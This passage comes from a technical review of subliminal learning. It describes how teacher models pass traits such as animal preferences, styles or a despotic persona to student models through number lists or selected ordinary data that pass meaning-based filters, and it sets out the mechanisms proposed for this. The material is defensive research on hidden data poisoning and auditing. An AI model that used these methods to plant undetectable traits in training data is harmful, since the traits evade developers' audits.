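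The theorem does not explain how traits pass between unrelated models. Associations that both models learned from human writing are one plausible route, but there are others. Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies of individual numbers carry much of the signal in Pythia, and a different model could learn those frequencies as easily as the original could. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models in the same family arrange their tokens in similar ways, which might make their output layers partly compatible even after separate training.

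Soft labels can pass a trait between different base models, but they can also reveal the trait directly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with a preference for bears, 26 of 30 pairs of different models showed transfer, and in 13 of the 30 the different model was a better teacher than one from the student's own base. In a related experiment, the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal, and almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Most of the transfer between those two models apparently came from the animal names, so the number-list results are better evidence about hidden signals.

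### Good teachers and good students

Swapping teacher and student can change the result a great deal, even between models of the same size and architecture. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia-160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little of it from any of them. Similarity between two models therefore can't be all that matters, because it is the same in both directions.

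To find the source of this asymmetry, Tang and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They first made teacher and student from the same checkpoint, at 15 points between step 25,000 and step 143,000. Transfer through number lists was weak at the earlier checkpoints and then rose sharply, at a different time in each model. A lack of preference doesn't explain the weak early transfer, because the early teachers already had a nearly perfect preference for their animal. A lack of shared weights doesn't explain it either, because teacher and student were copies of the same checkpoint and the theorem applied in full.

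The researchers then combined teachers and students from 13 different checkpoints, which gave 169 pairs for each model. A simple product described the results well:

$$\text{transfer}_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is how well checkpoint $i$ teaches and $b_j$ is how well checkpoint $j$ learns. With a correction for how close the two checkpoints are, this form explained 95–98% of the variation in Pythia, and 90–97% on pairs left out of the fit. The two abilities did not always develop together. The checkpoint at step 85,000 of Pythia-160M was a fairly good teacher but a poor student, and training on its numbers gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than it gave a student from the same checkpoint.

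In the soft-label experiments, the ability to teach also appeared before the ability to learn. Teachers from step 2,000 passed their preference to students from step 8,000 onwards, but teachers from those later checkpoints passed almost none to students from step 2,000, even though these teachers had a stronger preference. The researchers found the same pattern in all 33 sets of pairs they tested.

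A smaller test with five Pythia models of 410 million weights gave broadly similar results. The models differ in initialization and data order. Each served as both teacher and student, so the results form a five-by-five table. The trait was a tendency to write about films and television. To create the training data, the teacher only selected the preferred answer from pairs of existing answers to ordinary questions.

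The five same-model pairs on the diagonal did not stand out, although they should have if a shared base model were decisive. Transfer was strong mainly among two of the five models, in both directions, and data from one of those two worked best on every student. The experiment covered only one trait and one kind of carrier data, so the three weaker models might do better with another trait. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a student learns well only from a teacher that shares its base model.

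These differences are another reason not to trust a clean result from a single student, since the same outputs may affect a different model much more.

### Transfer between model families through ordinary text

Tang and colleagues cite two groups, Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) and Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), that transferred preferences between model families through filtered text. Draganov and colleagues used short, normal-looking answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B to pass on a liking for subjects such as Catholicism, New York City or Joseph Stalin. Although the answers had passed filters for references to the subject, students from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families also acquired the preferences and seemed about as susceptible as Gemma 3 12B itself.

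This result differs from Cloud and colleagues', where the base model mattered so much. The filtered answers still had faint associations with their subject. For instance, the New York model's answers tended to favour public transport as a solution to climate change. Any model that has read enough human writing could learn from such hints, whatever its weights, so this is not subliminal learning in the strict sense, although a person reading the answers might not notice anything unusual.

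The students' mistakes support this explanation. Some students trained on the answers favouring Stalin came to prefer Lenin, some trained on those favouring Catholicism preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, and some trained on those favouring the United Kingdom preferred Ireland. These students learned roughly the right area of meaning but missed the exact subject. This kind of transfer might pass on the general direction of a laboratory's research, but it would be a poor way to pass on an exact number or a password.

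## What in the data carries the trait

Researchers have compared number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls with lists from a neutral teacher, looking for statistical differences in particular numbers, at particular positions in the lists, and in how often each number appears. Others have produced the same effect by choosing the student's training data, without having a teacher write any of it.

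### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that certain numbers and animals are linked inside the model, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. They call these entangled tokens, and their main example is "owl" and "087". A teacher told to love owls gives "owl" a slightly higher probability even while it writes lists of numbers. This also raises the probability of "087", which appears in the lists slightly more often than usual. A student trained on these lists learns to write "087" more often, which also raises its probability of "owl".

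The link could arise in the last step of the model's computation. The output layer has a row of weights $u_i$ for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of that row with the final activations $h$:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

Training on "087" pushes $h$ towards the row for "087". If $h$ moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ along that row, the score for "owl" changes by $\varepsilon\, u_{\text{owl}} \cdot u_{087}$, so it rises if the two rows point partly in the same direction.

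A model typically has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand final activations, so the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix can't all be perpendicular. Zur and colleagues suggest that this limit, the softmax bottleneck, causes the entanglement between tokens. But the limit doesn't force any particular pair of rows to overlap much. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/64. A strong link between "owl" and "087" would have to come from how training arranged the rows.

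Zur and colleagues tested their idea by prompting. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love the number 087 and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the five most likely tokens. Telling the model to love the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with seven for fine-tuning on number lists. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in lists from that animal's teacher than in lists from the other teachers.

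The prompting result is weaker evidence about the output layer than it seems. A number in a prompt passes through every layer of the model, so it could affect the answer in many other ways. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of a "link" between an animal and a number: the two rise and fall together in the outputs, their output rows point in similar directions, the animal can be read from a hidden state, or that hidden state controls the answer. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. Some models also split a number such as 087 into several tokens, so the number has no single output row.

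*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained a student on soft labels for noise inputs, then replaced the output row for the trait with rows they chose. The preference leaked only when the new row overlapped with the trait's neighbouring tokens, so overlap in the output layer can carry a trait. In the number-list experiment, however, they found that entanglement contributed to the transfer but was not the main cause.

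To filter out entangled numbers, which usually have low probabilities, Zur and colleagues had an owl-loving GPT-4.1 nano write only tokens with a probability above 5%. The success rate fell from 60% to about 28%. Either some entangled numbers are more probable than expected, or something else carries the trait in the remaining cases.

### Divergence tokens

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked at positions in the lists instead of particular numbers. At most positions, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next token. The tokens on which they would differ are called divergence tokens. Suppose that a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and an owl teacher has written 982 where a cat teacher would have written 922. Both teachers would start with 9, but the cat teacher would write 2 next, so the owl teacher's 8 is a divergence token. The final 2 is not a divergence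 token if the cat teacher would also write 2 after "98".

An experimenter can mask a token by leaving it in the text but excluding it from the training loss. The student still reads the token but does not learn to write it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that masking the divergence tokens removed most of the transfer, while Nief and colleagues describe the transfer as eliminated. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that in the reverse test, students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait.

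One would expect these positions to matter, since a token that every teacher would write reveals little about which teacher wrote it. Teachers that agree on the most likely token can still give it different probabilities, and over thousands of random draws those differences could also have carried the trait. The masking result suggests that these differences contribute little.

Schrodi and colleagues also trained students only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Blank and colleagues report that the trait still passed, so entanglement can't be the full explanation. The entanglement explanation also implies that "087" should push a student towards owls wherever it appears, but the same digit can be a divergence token in one list and uninformative in another.

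Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature and found that a preference for cats passed best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. Such a teacher never writes an unlikely number by chance, so rare entangled numbers could not have carried that preference. A preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures. They suggest that the best temperature depends on the teacher's confidence at divergence tokens. A confident teacher would write the revealing digit every time if it always picked the most probable one, while a less confident teacher would reveal its preference only over many random draws.

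*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measures how concentrated the signal is in a few tokens. The researchers took 7,288 sequences from an owl-loving Qwen teacher and compared each token's log-probability under owl-loving and neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence. For a teacher prompted to be malicious, the figure was 71%. A student does not necessarily learn from each token in proportion to its share of the difference.

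*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compares masking divergence tokens with methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a student's behaviour. Masking divergence tokens worked best for most animals and models. But finding them requires other teachers for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for may not have those teachers. Divergence tokens also don't explain why a digit would move the student towards owls in particular. Blank and colleagues attribute this to a steering vector that the student learns.

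### Number frequencies

If the signal depends on where the teacher writes each number, rearranging the numbers should destroy it. Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept every number but separated it from the request and the numbers that originally came before it. Transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Schrodi and colleagues got the same result in Qwen and Gemma.

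Tang and colleagues got a different result in Pythia. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers from a biased teacher. They then took answers from the untrained base model and replaced every number with an independent random draw at those frequencies, so no number depended on the request or on any other number.

The table shows the results for Pythia-160M. The first three columns of figures give the student's average probability of naming the animal.

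| Animal | Teacher's own lists | Random draws at the same frequencies | Control | Share of transfer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 73.0% | 45.9% | 1.1% | 62% |
| Cat | 44.6% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 48% |
| Lion | 57.7% | 30.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| Pig | 32.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 69% |

The last column is the gain over the control from the random draws, divided by the gain from the teacher's own lists. This ratio ranged from 40% to 92% across these four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M.

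Transfer depended on which numbers were frequent, not just on how uneven the frequencies were. When the researchers randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same length, transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six tests. This fits the idea that certain numbers are linked to certain animals, but it doesn't show that the link is in the output layer.

The shares in the table probably exaggerate how much of the original signal was in the frequencies. These teachers had learned to stop early and wrote only about one number per answer, while the artificial lists had about ten, so the student trained on the lists saw many more numbers. When the lists were cut to one random number per answer, the share kept for dogs fell from 62% to 29%.

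An answer with one number has no internal order to destroy, so much of the missing signal is probably in which number the teacher writes after which request. In another test that supports this, Tang and colleagues removed the random starting numbers from the requests before training the student, but kept the teacher's answers. Transfer fell by about half on average across 102 teachers, even though the starting numbers were the same for biased and neutral teachers and so could not have carried the preference themselves.

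In four OLMo-1B models with a preference for elephants, randomly drawn lists kept only 5–36% of the transfer, and the share was lowest in the model with the strongest transfer from the teacher's own lists. Tang and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much of the signal is in the frequencies, which would also explain the earlier results in chat models. Within Pythia-160M, the share depended mainly on which checkpoint was the teacher. At two earlier checkpoints, randomly drawn lists worked about as well as the teacher's own. The OLMo tests used a different animal and different training settings, so the two model families may differ less than these ranges suggest.

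### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They answered 19,990 requests with numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. They then changed a model's favourite animal by masking some of the numbers.

To choose which ones, they first trained a student on all the numbers. For each number they then estimated how training on it would affect the student's favourite animal:

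$$\text{influence}_t = g_t \cdot q$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction in which training on token $t$ moves the weights, and $q$ is the direction that makes the model name elephants rather than other animals. A number with a positive influence pushes the student towards elephants. In random lists the positive and negative influences roughly cancel, but if the researchers mask the numbers with the most negative influence, the rest together push the student towards elephants.

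Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct named elephants 17% of the time before training. A new student named them 80% of the time after training with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked. Masking the same share of pro-elephant numbers instead reduced the rate almost to zero, and random masking had hardly any effect. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but the rates for snakes and orangutans reached only about 6–8%.

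The signal here was spread across many numbers. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by influence and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant tenth. This is compatible with the work on divergence tokens, because a teacher's trait may affect only a few positions in its lists, while any random number can have some influence on a student.

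The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data orders. A number's link to elephants therefore can't come mainly from associations in human writing, which these models would share.

Long and Paulo don't know why their method works, and its success doesn't show that teachers produce their signals in the same way. The method also requires access to the model's gradients and control over the training loss. Someone who received the lists without the mask would be training on ordinary random numbers.

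### Selecting from existing text

Aden-Ali and colleagues started with ordinary answers that other people had collected and kept the examples that a prompted model favoured.

Their argument begins with a simplified description of a language model. Let $s$ be a system prompt, $p$ a user's request and $r$ a response. Syla and Li give the central assumption as

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

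The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt, $\psi(p,r)$ represents the request and response together, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The vectors have roughly 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Earlier measurements on several language models support the approximation. In those measurements, this structure was absent before pretraining and developed during it.

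If $\varnothing$ means no system prompt, then $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$ is the change that the prompt makes. For any response,

$$\log \Pr[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle v_s, \psi(p,r)\rangle$$

This difference is positive if the prompt makes the response more likely. For an owl-loving teacher's own number lists, its average is the KL divergence between the model with the prompt and the model without it, which is never negative. Another assumption is that fine-tuning mostly changes $\phi(\varnothing)$ and not $\psi$. Training on the lists then moves the student in roughly the direction $v_s$, as if it had received the prompt.

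Each example can be almost uninformative. Suppose the difference averages 0.05 and has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. A single list is then very weak evidence about the prompt. Over 10,000 independent lists, however, the differences add up to about 500, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 100.

The same reasoning applies to text that no owl-loving model wrote, provided that someone selects examples with positive differences. Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data, in which each request has a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. They gave each pair the score

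$$\Delta = \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p,s]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p,s]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+ \mid p]}{\Pr[r^- \mid p]}$$

A high score means the system prompt strengthens the model's preference for $r^+$. The student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt, to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Preference data suit this method better than ordinary fine-tuning examples because the differences between responses point in more varied directions.

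In the experiments described in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, kept the top tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. When the trait was a favourite animal, they removed every example that mentioned that animal. One student then answered a question about personal budgeting with a warning about "the elephant in the bushes". In other experiments, students began to reply in a foreign language after training only on English text, or took on the persona of a despotic ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirms that the selected examples strengthen the trait more than a random subset of the same data does.

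The theory can also explain why these effects passed between model families, if different models have similar vectors $\psi$ for the same text. Number lists pass traits between different models much less easily, so these vectors are probably more similar across models for ordinary sentences than for arbitrary numbers. The selected responses may also hint at the trait without naming it, as the answers that favoured New York did.

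The formal theorem assumes that the scoring model and the student's starting model are similar. It guarantees only that the student's changes correlate with those the prompt would have made, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. Syla and Li interpret such effects as strengthening tendencies the student already has, rather than giving it entirely new information.

### Why filters for meaning miss the signal

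A filter based on meaning checks whether each example mentions or suggests the trait. An entangled number passes because only its frequency is unusual. Ten thousand lists of ten numbers from 0 to 999 would contain "087" about 100 times by chance. If a teacher wrote it 30% more often than that, it would appear in about one list in 77 instead of one in 100, which nobody would notice by reading the lists.

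A divergence token, such as the 8 in 982, looks normal unless the reader knows that another teacher model would have written a 2. In preference data, the relevant information is how much a system prompt would change the model's choice between two responses, and neither response needs to mention the prompt's subject.

In the clearest case, Long and Paulo's experiment, one student came to favor elephants and another almost stopped naming them, although both were trained on exactly the same lists. No filter based only on the text could have distinguished their training data.

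## What changes inside the student

An unusual digit in a list must somehow change the student's weights so that it prefers owls. In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed that the student learns a steering vector for the trait. The same month, Nief and colleagues argued, more sceptically, that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. The two accounts are more compatible than they look, but later experiments contradict parts of both.

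### The teacher vector and the student vector

A system prompt about cats changes the teacher's activations on every request. Part of the change depends on the request and part is always the same, and averaging over many requests isolates the constant part. If $h(s,x)$ is the residual stream for request $x$ under system prompt $s$, the teacher vector is

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

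The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes under a neutral prompt:

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

The requests are for number lists, and the basic measurement is taken at the marker that opens the model's answer. The teacher vector involves no training and the student vector doesn't involve the cat prompt, so their definitions don't guarantee that they match.

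Blank and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors over the first 1,000 training steps. It rose steadily for students of teachers with a trait and stayed at about 0.1 for control students. Unrelated vectors in a space this large would typically have a similarity closer to 0, so training on any number lists may move a student slightly along these vectors. To remove this shared part, the researchers subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. Each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's vector and was usually almost perpendicular to those of the other teachers.

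Traits other than animal preferences also passed to students. After training only on numbers, the student of a pirate teacher introduced itself as Captain Jack, and the student of a teacher with a preference for haiku described a river in three short lines of verse.

A student that only imitates numbers can learn such a vector because adding it to the activations changes the score of every token. Its effect on "cat" reflects what the vector means. Its effect on "347" may be an accident of the weights, but the teacher and student share the accident. The argument about the first training step works here too, with activations in place of weights. Let $J$ hold the derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activations, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the next token under the model's own probabilities. If the teacher's activations are the student's plus a small vector $v$,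 the average training signal pushes the student's activations in the direction

$$-\nabla_h L \approx J^\top \Sigma J\, v$$

As before, the inner product of this push with $v$ can't be negative. Blank and colleagues compared gradients on the cat teacher's numbers with gradients on neutral numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found the expected component along the cat vector, which was small but consistent.

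Students can learn a steering vector even if it has no meaning. The researchers also steered teachers with random vectors, had each teacher write 100,000 number lists, and found that students learned those vectors too. These students showed no recognisable trait, because a random vector doesn't correspond to one. When the vector stood for pirate speech or Shakespearean English, and could produce that style when added directly, the student acquired the style.

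### Removing and adding the vectors

Similar vectors could still be a side effect of whatever really causes the preference. To test this, Blank and colleagues undid the student's change along its own vector while it answered questions:

$$h' = h_{\text{student}} - \big[(h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{base}})\cdot \hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the student vector scaled to length 1. The operation leaves all the other changes from fine-tuning in place. It removed more than half of the trait. In the reverse test, adding the student vector to the base model raised the trait well above its normal rate, though in Qwen the increase was smaller than the one from fine-tuning.

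The teacher experiments gave clearer results. When the researchers removed the teacher vector but kept the cat prompt, training on the resulting numbers had almost no effect on a student's preference. They then steered the base model with the vector, without the prompt, and training on its numbers did pass on the preference.

The results were similar with code, paraphrased text, and a teacher fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about loving cats. That last teacher's student named cats only 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, and undoing the vector removed over 80% of it.

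A vector is therefore a major part of the mechanism in these models, but calling the mechanism a single steering vector oversimplifies it. In the Qwen test that added the student vector, the researchers measured the vector at layer 10 but added it at every layer, across the whole prompt. The teacher vector also reproduces only part of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Adding it at the answer marker lowered the base model's average loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the reduction from restoring the prompt itself.

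The account doesn't apply to the image classifier that learned digits from random noise. Training only that network's bias terms, which add the same numbers to the activations for every image, left its accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing.

### Steerability and failed transfer

If the student learns the teacher vector, a trait should transfer only when that vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals in Qwen. They steered the base model with each animal's vector, trained a student on each teacher's numbers, and compared how often the steered model and the student named the animal. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of the four transferred.

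Strong enough steering can make a model name an animal in answer to any question, even one about its least favourite animal. The researchers therefore limited the steering strength when they repeated the test in Llama and OLMo models. They counted only strengths at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers about its least favourite. The relationship held in these models too. Peacocks seemed to be an exception in Qwen, because steering worked well but the student learned nothing in two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

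Tang and colleagues also found a strong rank correlation between steerability and transfer in Pythia-160M. It was no longer detectable once they controlled for how strongly the teacher itself preferred the animal, which is cheaper to measure. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose steerability has a correlation of 0.75 with transfer and 0.90 with the teacher's preference, and that preference has a correlation of 0.85 with transfer. The correlation between steerability and transfer with preference held fixed is

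$$\frac{0.75 - 0.90 \times 0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.90^2)(1-0.85^2)}} \approx -0.07$$

This weakens the case for steerability as a predictor more than the case for the vector as a cause. If fine-tuning gives the teacher a vector that produces both its stated preference and its unusual numbers, then holding the preference fixed also removes most of the variation in the vector. The comparisons also differed between the two groups. The Pythia teachers learned their preferences by fine-tuning and differed in how well they had learned them, while the Qwen teachers had nearly identical prompts about different animals. It is unknown whether steerability would still predict which animals transfer in Qwen after the same adjustment.

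The vector account also explains why transfer usually fails between different models. Qwen and OLMo may both have a direction for cats, but there is no reason the two directions should have the same accidental effects on numbers. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own vectors made it less likely, on average, to produce the Qwen teachers' numbers. When they paired a teacher from one model with a student from the other for cats, dogs and tigers, the largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, and several rates fell. Numbers from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model raised the rate for cats by 65.7 points in a copy of itself, but by at most 0.7 points in four other sizes of Qwen2.5.

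These failures are compatible with the mostly small transfers that Tang and colleagues found between different models. The vector account allows two models to have vectors that affect numbers in slightly similar ways.

### LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct students at ten LoRA ranks. The table shows how often students named their teacher's animal.

| LoRA rank | Wolf | Cat | Eagle | Owl |
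|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 15.4% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 18.6% | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 29.8% | 19.9% | 17.3% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 10.6% | 35.3% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.1% |
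| 512 | 10.3% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% |

For wolves, the rate peaks at 50.4% at rank 32 and falls almost to the untrained model's level by rank 512. The rates for the other animals also rise and fall, with peaks at ranks from 8 to 128. Full fine-tuning had no effect. The researchers suggest that a student can match the teacher's digits either by learning the digit patterns directly or by taking on the preference that produced them. Taking on the preference is apparently easier at some ranks.

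Some rates, such as those for wolves at rank 1 and cats at rank 128, are well below the untrained model's. Training on numbers may lower these rates regardless of the teacher, so a control student at each rank would be a better baseline than the untrained model.

The curve also mixes the effect of rank with the effect of training speed. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank and set $\alpha = r$, so the LoRA addition was $BA$. They trained with a version of Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so each entry of $B$ moves by roughly the learning rate per step at any rank. But $BA$ is a sum of $r$ row-column products, so the full matrix can change much faster at rank 512 than at rank 1. A low-rank student may just need a higher learning rate. A high-rank student has more ways to fit 10,000 lists without the preference, and may need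 more lists before the preference becomes the best way to fit them all. The rise and fall is real for these settings, but it is weak evidence that low rank itself is the cause.

### A vector that depends on the prompt

Transfer in these experiments also depended on the system prompt, even though the prompts in question never mentioned animals. By default, Qwen's is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues also trained and tested students with an equivalent prompt about ChatGPT and OpenAI, and with an empty one. These are the results for wolves at rank 8:

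| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt almost always named wolves under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's default prompt. Someone who tested it only with the default would conclude that nothing had transferred.

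The 97.9% figure is an extreme case. Students with the other two training prompts named wolves about 18% of the time when tested with the ChatGPT prompt, so matching the prompts adds about 80 points rather than 89. Other animals barely transferred under the ChatGPT prompt. Across eight ranks, the rate never exceeded 1.3% for cats, 1.5% for owls or 12.6% for eagles.

The researchers traced the effect to particular tokens by switching the LoRA additions on and off at different positions in the prompt. Switching them on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere else recovered very little. The researchers then narrowed the effect to the feedforward blocks in the first half of the layers. These blocks process each token separately, whereas attention, the other main part of a layer, moves information between tokens. When the system prompt was empty,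 the same test traced the effect to the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat, since those were the only tokens that training and testing had in common.

They suggest that the preference tends to attach to a named entity, because models normally look up facts about an entity in these early blocks. The evidence for this part is mixed. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" strengthened transfer for wolves and owls but nearly eliminated it for cats. A nonsense prompt with no entity in it still produced eagles in 46.2% of answers at rank 32.

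Another result connects these findings to steering vectors. Singular value decomposition splits the LoRA matrix $BA$ into pairs of directions, in order of strength:

$$BA = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i w_i^\top$$

The first pair acts like a rank-1 LoRA addition, always adding the same direction, $u_1$, in proportion to how well the input matches $w_1$. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, keeping only the first pair in each matrix recovered most of the preference. If the activations at "Qwen" match $w_1$ and those at most other words do not, the student has in effect learned a steering vector that it adds mainly at "Qwen".

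An experiment with copied activations supports this reading. The researchers took the outputs of the early feedforward blocks from a student that had the preference and inserted them into the base model under the ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared, even when they inserted the outputs at other words. It did not appear when they inserted them at the last token before the answer, so later attention layers probably have to process the signal first. The signal is therefore fairly general, but its trigger depends on "Qwen". Blank and colleagues measured and tested the student vector with a neutral prompt, so their tests would not have revealed this dependence.

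### Optimizers and full fine-tuning

Blank and colleagues also failed to get transfer from full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Both groups concluded that this kind of transfer depends on low-rank training. Tang and colleagues then obtained transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning, so low-rank training is not always necessary.

Traits can probably pass between Qwen models under full fine-tuning too. In another experiment, Blank and colleagues gave teachers steering vectors for styles such as pirate speech. Students picked up the styles from numbers under full fine-tuning, though less strongly than with LoRA. Each of those teachers wrote 100,000 lists, compared with 10,000 in the experiments that failed, and the steering may also have been stronger than a prompt. The results on full fine-tuning therefore seem to differ because the models and settings differ. LoRA makes the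 effect much easier to produce with a small dataset, which matters because many people fine-tune models with LoRA.

The role of the optimizer remains disputed. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen students trained with SGD did not acquire the love of cats, even when they fitted the numbers as well as students trained with Adam. They traced this to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which mask the weak signal along the teacher vector under SGD, whereas Adam shrinks the steps for those weights.

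The preference did transfer when the researchers froze the 10% of weights whose updates Adam had scaled down most and used the same step size for the rest. Even on their own evidence, then, transfer doesn't require continuous adaptation, as long as something stops the outlier weights from dominating the updates.

Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in Pythia with plain SGD, including with full fine-tuning, but at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. They cite a similar finding by George Morgulis and John Hewitt (2026). Subliminal learning therefore does not always require an adaptive optimizer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as their usual optimizer, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. The most likely reason is an overlooked difference in the training, but nobody has identified it.

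### Prompted and steered teachers

The most direct challenge to the vector account came in August 2026. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compares students whose teachers had a system prompt with students whose teachers had a steering vector, using Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both kinds of student acquired preferences for animals. Students of steered teachers also learned an addition to the residual stream that closely matched the teacher's vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where the researchers had applied the vector. Students of prompted teachers showed only a weak match, and only in the last few layers.

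This comparison alone is not decisive, because the researchers used a different vector from that of Blank and colleagues. They asked the model to "Tell me about" each of 55 animals and subtracted the average activations from those for cats, which gives a direction for cats as a topic. Blank and colleagues' teacher vector is the shift caused by a prompt to love cats, measured while the model prepares to write numbers. A student could learn this shift and still show little resemblance to the topic direction.

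Another experiment in the same work avoids this problem. The researchers froze all the student's weights and trained only a steering vector, starting from zero, to make the teacher's numbers more probable. This produced a stronger preference than LoRA did when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but it failed when they came from a prompted teacher. Training could have found any vector, so the choice of reference direction can't explain the failure.

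However, the vector could act at only one layer (14 in Gemma and 21 in Llama), whereas a prompt changes activations at every layer. In Qwen, Blank and colleagues often had to add their vectors at every layer. The work on LoRA suggests that the layer matters, since the signal in Qwen entered through the first half of the network and only at certain words. A vector added in the middle of the network or later might act too late to imitate that signal.

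The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Blank and colleagues' paper. A steered teacher passes on its vector almost exactly, while a prompted teacher passes on a change that one direction captures well in Qwen but that a constant vector at a single layer fails to capture in Gemma 2B and Llama. It is still disputed whether this difference comes from the models or the tests, and running both sets of tests on the same students would do much to settle it. Preferences are also an easy case for any explanation based on vectors, because skills are much harder to reproduce with a steering vector.

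In these experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct students of prompted teachers reached rates of almost 100%, whereas Nief and colleagues saw nearly no transfer in the same model. Different training settings most likely explain the conflict. The successful students trained on 30,000 lists rather than 10,000, and the researchers had searched for settings that suited each model.

The same work adds evidence that the link between animals and numbers is accidental. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened a link made of learned associations. The noise hardly changed the models' preferences before training, so it probably created new accidental links that teacher and student shared. The researchers tried only one version of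 this test and caution that it shows sensitivity to noise but doesn't prove that accidental structure drives transfer in ordinary models.

### How small pushes add up

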